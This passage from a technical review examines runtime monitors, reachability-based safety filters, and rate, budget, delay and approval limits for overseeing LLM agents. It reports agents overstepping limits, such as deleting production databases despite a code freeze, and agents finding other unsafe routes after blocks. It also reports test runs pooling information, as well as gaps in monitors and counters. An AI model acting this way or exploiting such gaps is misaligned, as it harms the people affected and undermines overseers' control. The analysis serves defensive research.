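The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where every safe run also triggered an alarm, so the alarm carried no information. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. An overseer who must intervene in time on every run can rely only on the shortest warning.

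The household agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agents completed 59.38% of tasks. Adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe runs to 14.07% and completed tasks to 47.74%. Halting the agents at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs to 2.60%, but they completed only 10.42% of tasks.

Wang and colleagues also derive a PAC guarantee for their chains, which limits the error in the predicted probability of staying safe. The guarantee requires at least 185 recorded runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and in some cases far more. To see whether the monitor would be useful with little data, they used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee did not apply to the chains they tested.

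*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted similar chains to runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A formal test on the data rejected the Markov assumption. Using the previous state as well as the present one raised next-state prediction accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%, but did not improve the monitor's detection rate.

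They call a state a "point of no return" if the agent has at least an 85% chance of causing a violation within five steps. In viability theory, the term means a state from which the overseer can no longer prevent failure. An agent that has read confidential data and is about to email it may meet the first definition but not the second, since a filter can still block the email.

### Why a forecast is not a bound

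Fixing how the agent chooses its actions turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain. Heck and colleagues define the lowest and highest probabilities of failure over all possible ways of choosing actions. A perfectly accurate forecast for one agent lies between these two probabilities, but only the highest is an upper bound on the probability that any agent fails.

Suppose an agent sends one payment in a thousand to an unapproved account. If conditions stay the same, a chain fitted to its records would correctly predict a 2% chance of at least one such payment in the next 20. But if an attacker hides an instruction to pay an unapproved account in an invoice and the agent obeys it, the chance becomes 100%. More records of ordinary days would make the forecast more precise only for days without such an attack. In the file-system test, the certificate based on the logged agent's behaviour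 failed for this reason.

Some methods leave out rare actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns recorded runs into a small state machine in milliseconds and uses it to predict failures and stop runs early. The machine contains only steps that appear in those runs. The *ProbGuard* chains for household agents give a small probability to possible steps that are missing from the records, but this is still far from assuming the worst case.

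Intervening can also make a forecast out of date. Ray proves that once blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, records of the agent running freely may not show how it will behave behind a filter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an example in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The worst-case calculation already covers an agent that tries another permitted route after a refusal.

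Newer systems use a language model to predict the consequences of each action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on four agents. When a predicted bad outcome could block an action, all four agents followed safety rules better in digital office work, but the share of household tasks with a confirmed safe result fell for three of them. Predictions further ahead were much less reliable. Some of the safety gains remained even after the researchers corrupted the predictions, so they did not depend entirely on accurate predictions.

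Forecasts are still useful for deciding when to call in a person, since they can detect suspicious behaviour that a filter permits. A filter with a worst-case certificate could limit the damage when the forecast is wrong.

### From calls to seconds

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers T executed calls, and refused proposals don't count toward T. If at most r calls can execute per second, the T calls take at least about T/r seconds.

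An agent's typical speed does not establish its maximum rate, r. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls made by 43 developers' coding agents. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds to write its output and the tools took 0.1 seconds to run. At that pace, 20 consecutive calls take about 100 seconds, and the 3.7 steps of warning from *SafetyDrift* last about 19 seconds. But some calls finished within milliseconds, and agents sometimes made four or more calls in a single step. A faster model would also shorten the 4.9 seconds. T/r is a guarantee only if something enforces the maximum rate across all the agents that share the same access.

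Each call must also have a limited effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the most common tool runs commands, and that calls lasted anywhere from milliseconds to hours. One command can start a program that sends a thousand emails, yet it would count as one call in the certificate. The analyst therefore has to either forbid such commands or include everything the program might do among the call's possible outcomes. No algorithm can work out those outcomes for every program.

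The state can also change over time without any call. If an approval expires after ten minutes, or a daily limit resets at midnight, the model must include a clock as a state variable. Otherwise, the same call in the same state could have different effects at different times, which would break the Markov assumption.

If these conditions hold, an overseer who checks every Δ seconds and has a latency of τ needs a certificate that covers at least r × (Δ + τ) calls, plus any that can go through in an initial burst. If Δ + τ is OpenAI's total of 60 minutes and 35 seconds and the agent makes ten calls a second, T must be at least 36,350, whereas Baheri and Wei's tests covered tasks of 16 and 10 calls. To keep the total risk at 1% over 36,350 calls, each call could have at most about a one in 3.6 million chance of causing harm. At one call a minute, the certificate would need to cover only 61 calls,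 and the limit per call would be about one in 6,000.

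## Reachability analysis applied to language models

Baheri and Wei's filter requires engineers to describe an agent's environment in a few predicates and list every outcome of every call. Other researchers have tried to bring reachability analysis closer to the language model itself by applying it to a car that a model steers, to the consequences of an agent's actions as described in text, and to the hidden states inside a model. The guarantee gets weaker as the analysis moves closer to the model, because engineers know how a car moves but have to learn most of the other dynamics from data.

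### Checking a language model's driving decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) lets a language model choose what a self-driving car does, but checks each choice before the car carries it out. The software describes the traffic to the model in words, and the model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines a change of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (stay, left or right).

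The software turns each pair into a condition on the car's movement. "Accelerate", for example, means that the acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s². The software then computes every state the car can reach while meeting the condition, and removes those in which the car would overlap another vehicle's predicted position. If no states are left at some moment within the planning horizon, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If all three fail, or the model responds too late, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

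In one test, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead took up all the remaining space. Keeping the same speed in the right-hand lane also failed, but slowing down in the current lane passed. When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to the condition, slowing down failed too, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe plan therefore brought it to a stop.

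The bound holds whatever the language model writes, because physics limits what any decision can do. The analysis assumes that the car can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s². The highway tests make worst-case predictions over 1.6 seconds, and in that time the car can end up at most ½ × 6 × 1.6², or 7.7, metres from where it would have been at constant speed. For other vehicles, the analysis assumes a limit of 12 m/s², which gives 15.4 metres.

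In simulated highway traffic, Lin and colleagues compared their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without such a check. The table shows the share of the 30 runs in each case that had no collision.

| Method | Lighter traffic, four lanes | Dense traffic, four lanes | Dense traffic, five lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| Check against the likeliest movements of other cars | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
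| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Check against all possible movements of other cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Thirty runs without a crash are weak evidence on their own, since they are consistent with a crash rate of almost 10%. The proof behind the worst-case check is a better reason to trust it. With the check, the car covered 113.6 metres in lighter traffic, slightly less than DiLu's 116.5, and used the fail-safe action in 3.8% of steps. Adding traffic rules raised that share to 25.9% and cut the distance to 85.6 metres.

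The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so a real car could not have waited for GPT-4o. Checking all twelve possible pairs of actions was also faster than asking a language model. The model contributes a preference among the actions, but safety comes entirely from the check and the fail-safe plan.

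Because the computed reachable set is an over-approximation, an empty set rules an action out, but a non-empty one does not prove the action safe. The lasting guarantee comes from always having a fail-safe plan that leads to a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. This guarantee also assumes that other drivers keep to the traffic rules and limits in the model. Lin and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real vehicle.

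### Replacing the equations with learned models

Nobody has equations of motion for a conversation or a spilled drink, so Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed using an AI model's internal representation of the situation as the state. They treat a conversation as a game in which the AI is the defender and must prepare for the user's worst plausible response, whereas the AI is the opponent when an overseer guards against an agent. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help making popcorn. If the chatbot just recommends a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. The safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

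Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter has a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid harm, and a monitor, which predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action. If not, the filter replaces the action. They prove that if the monitor approves the starting state, the system never enters the failure set, whatever the AI proposes and whatever the user does within the assumed limits. The proof requires the monitor's predictions to be correct. The failure set contains only what the AI recognises as failure, and they acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone.

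Roboticists have developed the main technique for building such filters. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. If the arm pulls too fast, a spill becomes inevitable before any sweets have fallen out. Their latent safety filter learns three things from data:

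- a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it
- a classifier, which recognises latent states that show a failure
- a value function, which the filter learns by trying out actions inside the world model instead of on the real robot

The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a robot that had only learned to imitate demonstrations. Other groups have since adapted the technique. For example, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies it to a walking robot.

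### Recovery instead of refusal

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies reachability analysis to language-model agents. Most guardrails for language models only block a dangerous output, which does not help an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces the dangerous action with one that leads back to safety.

The state, z, summarises the text the agent has seen. The margin comes from what actually happens, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. If action a leads to the world state s′ and the summary z′, the value function satisfies

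V(z) = max over a, of min{ margin(s′), average of V(z′) }

Unlike the exact value function, this one has no opponent. Once ReGuard steps in, it chooses the action itself, so the agent cannot work against it. The equation averages over chance events instead of assuming the worst. An action that leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 and a doomed state worth −1 therefore averages 4.5 and can pass as safe.

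Training on this equation directly is unreliable because it can have several solutions. Suppose a system stays forever in a state with a margin of 5. The true value is 5, but V = min{5, V} also holds for 3 or −100. Pandya and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which other researchers had developed for robots:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × margin(s′) + γ × min{ margin(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

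Q(z, a) is the value of taking action a now and the best actions afterwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1. In the example, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) × 5 + γ × min{5, V}, and 5 is the only solution. In general, each exact update multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge on one answer.

The discount makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin will be 1 for the next n steps and then fall to −1 and stay there, whatever anyone does. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, as in ReGuard, this is above zero once n reaches 69, so a state 70 steps from an unavoidable failure looks safe. ReGuard's tests were too short for this to matter much, but an office agent may make hundreds of calls in one task.

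### Three tests of the guardrail

ReGuard is a further-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In the first test, it read a description of a car's surroundings and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. For this task, the training also rewarded reaching the end of the track.

| Driver | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail trained on the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
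| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the version that was given the exact position, although ReGuard received only text. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no special training for the task and are far behind the models of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

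ReGuard's errors were mostly failures to recognise actions from which it could not recover. It recognised only 56% of these, but correctly approved 99% of the actions from which it could recover. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem requires a monitor that correctly identifies unrecoverable actions, so the theorem does not apply to ReGuard.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to guard other driving agents, and compared it with Llama Guard, a guardrail that they retrained for the task. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action. Giving it a good recovery policy barely helped, because it had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to recover. The researchers trained ReGuard's monitor and recovery policy together, so it tended to intervene while recovery was still possible.

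In the second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference. The task also has a simple exact solution, since removing the five most expensive items always gives the lowest total.

In the third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which way to steer, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who did the opposite of what it advised unless the advice sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write in capitals for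 this driver. This is useful in an emergency, but Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that systems able to plan a user's reactions could also manipulate people.

### Predicting harmful text from hidden states

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and each token changes the model's internal state. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats this process as a dynamical system. Because the full internal state grows with every token, the paper instead uses a fixed-length list of numbers taken from the model's twentieth layer at the latest token. This list omits some of the information that determines the next token, so two situations with the same list can continue differently.

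The failure set comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, so a text is in the failure set if the classifier considers it at least 50% likely to be offensive. The value is the smallest margin from the current token, t, to the end of the text, T:

V(zₜ) = the minimum of margin(zₛ), over every token s from t to T

Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so each state has only one future and this formula includes no choices by anyone. V, which they describe as capturing the worst case, measures the worst moment in that one future, not the worst outcome an attacker could cause. The text can leave the predicted path if the model picks tokens with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, or if the user sends another message.

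With only one possible continuation, anyone could also find V by letting the model finish and checking the result. The learned function is useful because it estimates V before the text exists. For Llama 2 7B, the main version of the monitor recognised 98.5% of unsafe answers and 75.0% of safe ones. About 14% of this model's answers in one test set were unsafe. At that rate, 1,000 answers would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

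The alarm came seven to ten tokens ahead on average. At 50 tokens a second, ten tokens take a fifth of a second, which is enough time for an automatic filter to respond but not for a person.

When V falls below a threshold, the steering method tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest V. Karnik and Bansal tested it on prompts that had previously led to unsafe answers. Between 54% and 85% of the new answers were safe, depending on the model. The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the answers, so the results would not reflect harm that it misses. Steering could also make the text nonsensical, as in one answer that asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

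Other researchers do include the user's influence. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method for estimating which outputs a user can obtain from a model through a series of prompts. In one example, a user tried to control the formality of text from Google's Gemma 3 4B. After five rounds of corrections, the reachable outputs covered barely half the range of formality. *GenCtrl* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such estimates, concludes that control over these models is fragile. These estimates help show whether ordinary instructions work. But they come from sampled inputs, so they do not rule out that an unusual prompt could produce outputs outside the estimated range.

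### What remains of the guarantee

If the dynamics, the failure set and the value function are all learned, an error in any of them can hide a danger. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot would avoid failure according to those models, which may not match the real world.

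*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can share one latent state when that state leaves out the detail that distinguishes them. The filter must then block both or allow both. A shopping agent would face this problem if two items looked identical on the page but one renewed every month.

A learned failure set is also hard to change, because most latent filters must be retrained whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure with an image while the robot is running, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets the user describe it in words. The language-conditioned filter reduced violations but generalized only partly to constraints it was not trained on. If the filter misinterprets a new instruction, its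 value function protects against the wrong thing.

Researchers who build these filters have a reasonable case for them. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, but add that ordinary guardrails offer none either and cannot recover from danger. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls such filters indispensable for tasks that are hard to model, even without strict guarantees. Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances to get stronger as AI models improve. Better models should make fewer errors on average, but more capable agents may also be better at finding the errors that remain.

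Statistical methods can measure some of the remaining error. *When World Models Lie* (2026) corrects the learned value for mistakes in the world model, and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines learned filters with a correction that adapts as new data arrive. An adaptive correction works even when new cases differ from earlier ones, but it only limits the share of errors over a long run, and a single error can allow an irreversible act. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned systems "will likely limit us to statistical assurances in the foreseeable future".

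Exact bounds can be computed when the learned component is simple enough. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) computes them for the output of a small linear component that detects whether a prompt is a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training. The bounds show how far small changes to the input can move the component's score, but they do not cover what the language model will write.

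None of these learned filters gives an overseer an intervention window. They are built on the assumption that the replacement action takes effect immediately, and a classifier's score is not a distance that can be converted into seconds. For some failures, a fixed limit would work better. In the shopping test, a payment card with a $50 limit would have kept every purchase within the budget, whatever the agent left in the cart.

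## Limits on rate and permission that make a bound true

An engineer can decide how much change during the overseer's delay is acceptable and restrict the agent's actions so that it cannot exceed that amount, rather than compute how much the agent could change. The payment card with a $50 limit is one example of this approach.

### Designing a filter around the reachable set

Control engineers already design such restrictions for machinery. In *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) consider a plant whose controller sends commands over a network to actuators such as motors and valves. An attacker who breaks in can replace these commands with any others up to a known strength. They aim to design a filter between the network and the actuators that alters every command so that no sequence of commands can drive the plant into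 a dangerous state.

The filter has a memory, so the calculation combines the state of the plant and the state of the filter into one list of numbers, z. The dynamics are dz/dt = Az + Bu, where u is the incoming command and the filter's settings appear in A and B. A computer searches for good settings and, at the same time, for a matrix Q that defines an ellipsoid:

E = { z : zᵀQz ≤ 1 }

The result has to meet three conditions:

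- No permitted command can push the state out of E, so E contains every state the attacker can reach from inside it.
- The part of E that describes the plant lies inside the safe set.
- The filtered commands do not differ from the originals by more than a chosen factor, so the controller can still do its job.

In Escudero and colleagues' example, the plant has one process variable and two actuators. Commands have a strength of at most 2, and each actuator's state must stay between about −8 and 8. Without a filter, the computed ellipsoid extended beyond the safe set, and they concluded that an attacker could damage the actuators. Adding the filter kept the ellipsoid inside the safe set.

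The unfiltered plant was already safe, and the over-approximation raised a false alarm. Each actuator follows dx/dt = −150x + 100u. If u is at most 2, an actuator that starts at rest can never exceed 100 × 2/150, or about 1.3. The filter passes on slightly less than half of each command, so the controller would lose more than half its strength to prevent something that could not happen. The guarantee for the filtered plant still holds, but the example shows that a loose reachable set can lead engineers to forbid far more than they need to.

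A limit must also be enforced where the agent cannot bypass it, so a written instruction is not enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts how an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze in July 2025, after acknowledging the instruction not to touch production. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze. The paper also reports that nothing enforced one of the limits in its own system, which was discovered only after the proofs were complete. Asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement would have revealed the gap earlier.

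### Throttling connections

Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, posed a similar problem in the early 2000s. Williamson (2002), in *Throttling Viruses*, noted that worms spread far faster than people could respond. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, whereas a machine in ordinary use makes fewer connections and often reconnects to the same ones. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

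Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that limits the rate of connections to new destinations. It keeps a list of the last five destinations and allows connections to those immediately. Other requests wait in a queue, and the program releases requests to one new destination per second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections.

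The Nimda worm filled the queue in 0.25 seconds, and one of its connections got through. A test worm that made 20 attempts a second took 5.4 seconds to fill it, and five got through. A worm that tried only one new machine per second would never fill the queue, but the release rate would still limit it to about 3,600 new machines an hour.

Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it down, although they reduced its traffic. With throttles on three quarters of the machines, it infected only about half the network in the same time and had not reached every machine after 70 minutes. With throttles on all 16, it did not spread.

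The throttle had little effect on normal use. Researchers who installed it reported no slowdown. In simulations with recorded office traffic, most traffic passed without delay, and the throttle never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm. These results were preliminary, but the design also limits the harm from mistakes, since a legitimate connection is usually only delayed briefly.

The limit applies to each machine separately, so it does not cap the total. If every infected machine infected one more each second, a single infected machine would lead to 1,024 after ten seconds. The same problem arises when many copies of an AI agent can run.

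### Working out a rate

Suppose an agent maintains a customer database, and the company can repair up to 1,000 wrongly altered records. Monitoring takes at most 60 seconds to detect a problem, a person takes at most 300 seconds to decide, and the halt takes at most 35 seconds, as in OpenAI's Control Room. The latency, τ, is therefore 395 seconds. An agent that can alter r records a second can alter 395r before the halt takes effect, so

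r ≤ 1,000/395, or about 2.5 records a second

The table shows how much faster the agent could work if the overseer were quicker.

| Improvement | Latency (s) | Permitted rate (records/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 395 | 2.5 |
| The halt is immediate | 360 | 2.8 |
| The person decides in half the time | 245 | 4.1 |
| Software decides immediately | 95 | 10.5 |

The limit also depends on how the software counts changes. If it allows an initial burst of 200 records, then 200 + 395r must be at most 1,000, which lowers r to 2.0. A quota of 150 records per clock minute averages 2.5 a second, but a period of 395 seconds can overlap eight clock minutes. An agent could then alter 1,200 records, so the quota must drop to 125.

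An honest agent has to obey the same cap. At 2.5 records a second, updating a million records takes more than four and a half days.

The 60-second detection time is the hardest number to guarantee. If the changes look normal and nobody notices them for an hour, the agent can alter almost 10,000 records without exceeding the cap.

A limit on the total does not depend on detection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that scores each resource by the damage its misuse could cause and sets a ceiling on the running total for a session, with a separate ceiling for irreversible effects. Software outside the model updates the total before each action runs. A ceiling of 1,000 records would stop the agent there even if nobody had noticed a problem. It would also stop an honest agent, and someone would have to check the agent's work before renewing the budget. If the budget were renewed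 automatically, the ceiling would limit only the rate.

Runaway spending is a good case for such limits because the harm builds up gradually. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and explains how a retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

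Ye and Tan also gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems, with and without limits on tokens and rounds of revision. The limits cut average token use by 90%. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Dividing the limit among copies

If the company runs 20 copies of the agent, they must share the limit of 2.5 records a second, so each copy can alter about one record every eight seconds. If each copy had the full allowance, together they could alter 20,000 records before the halt took effect.

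If each copy gets an equal share of the allowance, the shares of idle copies go unused. A single counter at the database lets busy copies use the whole allowance. It also limits copies the overseer does not know about, as long as there is no other route to the records.

Ye and Tan divide the budget more flexibly. An agent can pass parts of its budget to sub-agents, but the parts can never add up to more than the whole. Unused budget returns to a common pool. In 50 research tasks, the allocations never exceeded the total. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it, because the software can count a call's tokens only after the call ends.

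The same delay in counting would let the copies exceed the limit on records. If one call can alter 100 records and the counter updates only afterwards, each of the 20 copies can start a last call just below its limit. Together they could exceed the limit by almost 2,000 records. The software therefore has to reserve the full size of each call before running it, as Muruaga's does.

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never do more damage than the agent that created it could. But the proof covers a single chain of delegation, so it does not rule out 20 sub-agents each using the same remaining budget. To prevent that, the sub-agents need either one shared counter or a budget divided among them, as in Ye and Tan.

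### Delaying or approving an action

Under a rate cap, each change takes effect immediately. The company could instead hold every change for a fixed time before making it final. If the delay is longer than 395 seconds and a halt cancels everything still waiting, the overseer can stop all the wrong changes, however many there are. Detection still has to work within 60 seconds.

A real case shows the value of such a delay. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a routine task at a company that makes rental-management software, and that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Nobody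 could have intervened within nine seconds, but 48 hours is more than 400 times the latency in the earlier database example.

Software can also hold an agent's actions until it has checked them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs file changes in a temporary copy of the workspace and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of a task, the system either releases everything or discards it. This catches problems that no single step reveals, such as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel.

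In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 of these actions, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of failure that Cordon addresses, so this result is little evidence of how well it handles other failures. Cordon's guarantee also covers only the tools that run through it.

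*Atomix* and *CoAgent* apply the same idea to several agents working at once. *Atomix* (2026) delays irreversible effects until the system is ready to finalize the whole group of actions. *CoAgent* (2026) has each tool save what it needs to undo an action before taking it, such as a copy of a database before deletion. Sending an email or making a payment can't be undone, so *CoAgent* refuses those calls until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

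Approval before execution goes further. It removes the race between the agent and the overseer, because a late decision only delays the work.

The table compares the three designs for a job of 10,000 legitimate changes, assuming that the agent can make 100 changes a second when nothing limits it and that a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each approval.

| Design | Time for the job | Possible harm if detection takes at most 60 s | Possible harm if nobody notices |
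|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cap of 2.5 changes a second | 66 minutes | 1,000 records | No limit |
| Delay of 395 seconds | 8 minutes | None | No limit |
| Approval of each change | 83 hours | Mistaken approvals only | Mistaken approvals only |

Approving every change is impractical here. One reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour, so even an agent working at the capped rate would need 76 reviewers. They would also be prone to approval fatigue.

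Companies can reduce the burden by requiring approval only for irreversible steps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those with a partial remedy, and those with no remedy. It argues that better tools can make an action already taken easier to reverse, but a better model cannot. For example, if a database keeps old versions of its records, the agent can change the records without approval and ask only before deleting the old versions.

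In the *Cordon* tests, one approval per workflow was enough. A fixed policy of approving every request increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds (22.7%), so the tests did not measure how long a careful human reviewer would take.

### Harms that do not add up

A rate cap works for altered records because the company can tolerate some of them, but it does not work when even one harmful action is too many. An agent limited to one payment a day can still make a wrong payment. Limiting the amount helps if the only harm is lost money, but not if any payment to a certain person would be illegal.

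Secrets are even harder to protect with a rate limit. To keep an agent from sending out a 16-character password within 395 seconds, the company would have to limit the agent's outgoing text to less than one character every 25 seconds. A legitimate email of 2,000 characters would then take almost 14 hours to send. Even that limit would not protect a secret that fits in one character, such as whether a merger will go ahead.

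Faster oversight does not solve this problem if it comes after the harm. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had agents check after each step whether they had caused an incident and, if so, try to repair it. The checks took an average of 7 to 12 seconds, depending on the type of agent, and the repairs took 11 to 26 seconds. But Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable for 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task because the harm was irreversible. Those categories included posting sensitive files online and deleting sensitive files.

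For such harms, the company has to remove the permission or require approval. Sometimes it is enough to forbid a combination of permissions. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files, even though each permission is harmless on its own. Muruaga's system can block an agent from using both in the same session.

Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly into the agent's run, so the test didn't depend on whether a model would fall for an attack. On one benchmark, the success rate of data theft was between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, and fell to zero. Limiting agents to actions relevant to the declared task reduced successful destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%. Some destructive actions still got through because they resembled the task. The restrictions also lowered the agents' success at legitimate work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and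 13.9 in another.

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that can limit, in bits, two flows of information, which it calls influence and feedback. In a replay of recorded attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1, a 32-bit cap on each flow reduced the attack success rate only from 4.1% to 3.1%, and the agent completed fewer tasks. When the agent's requests required a user's approval, no attacks succeeded, even without a cap.

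A real reviewer will sometimes make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to cause these harms. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests, the risk grows with each attempt, as it did with the bank's fraud filter. Stopping the agent after its third refused request keeps the risk to about 3%.

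## Where the guarantee fails for agents acting over networks

A company can cap the changes its own database accepts, but an agent on a network also acts on other people's computers. The guarantee requires a complete state, a complete list of actions, correct calculations, a maximum latency, an intervention that works, and a failure set that covers the harms that matter. All six are harder to ensure for an agent on a network than for a cart on a track.

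### Systems that nobody has modelled

Suppose an agent maintains a manufacturer's price list, and three retailers run software that reads the list every hour and adjusts their prices. The manufacturer can model the list but cannot see inside the retailers' software. One wrong price might set off an alert at one retailer and cause 10,000 sales at a loss at another, depending on facts that are missing from the modeled state.

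An analyst can treat every outside system as hostile. The model then groups the retailers' software with the agent and allows it to send back anything at any time. This over-approximates what the outside systems can do without requiring any knowledge of them, and it can still support a guarantee about the manufacturer's own systems. For example, if the order system accepts at most 1,000 orders a day, that limit holds whatever the retailers send.

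The same assumption is useless for protecting the retailers. If any price change could have any effect on them, the agent is always one step from failure, and the kernel is empty for an overseer who reacts afterwards. The manufacturer must either approve each price before the agent publishes it or leave the retailers' losses out of F.

The model can also contain wrong facts. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real organisations during security tests. In the Anthropic and Google cases, test environments that should have been offline had a live internet connection, although the account of Google's case relies on press reports and company statements. A reachability calculation for those tests would have started from the wrong state, so its results would not have applied to them.

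Raftari concludes that someone has to verify the boundary while the agent is running. For example, a program outside the agent's control could try to reach the internet every minute and halt the test if it succeeds. An open connection would then last little more than a minute, but only if the program tried that route.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Raftari argues that an agent with a command line, a web browser, a memory and credentials can find paths that its designers did not anticipate. Separate runs can also work together. In the OpenAI case, agents in different test runs exchanged information, so runs with separate limits acted as one system. If 100 runs may each read ten customer records and can pool what they find, together they can assemble 1,000. An analyst who computed a bound for only one run would have missed this combined effect.

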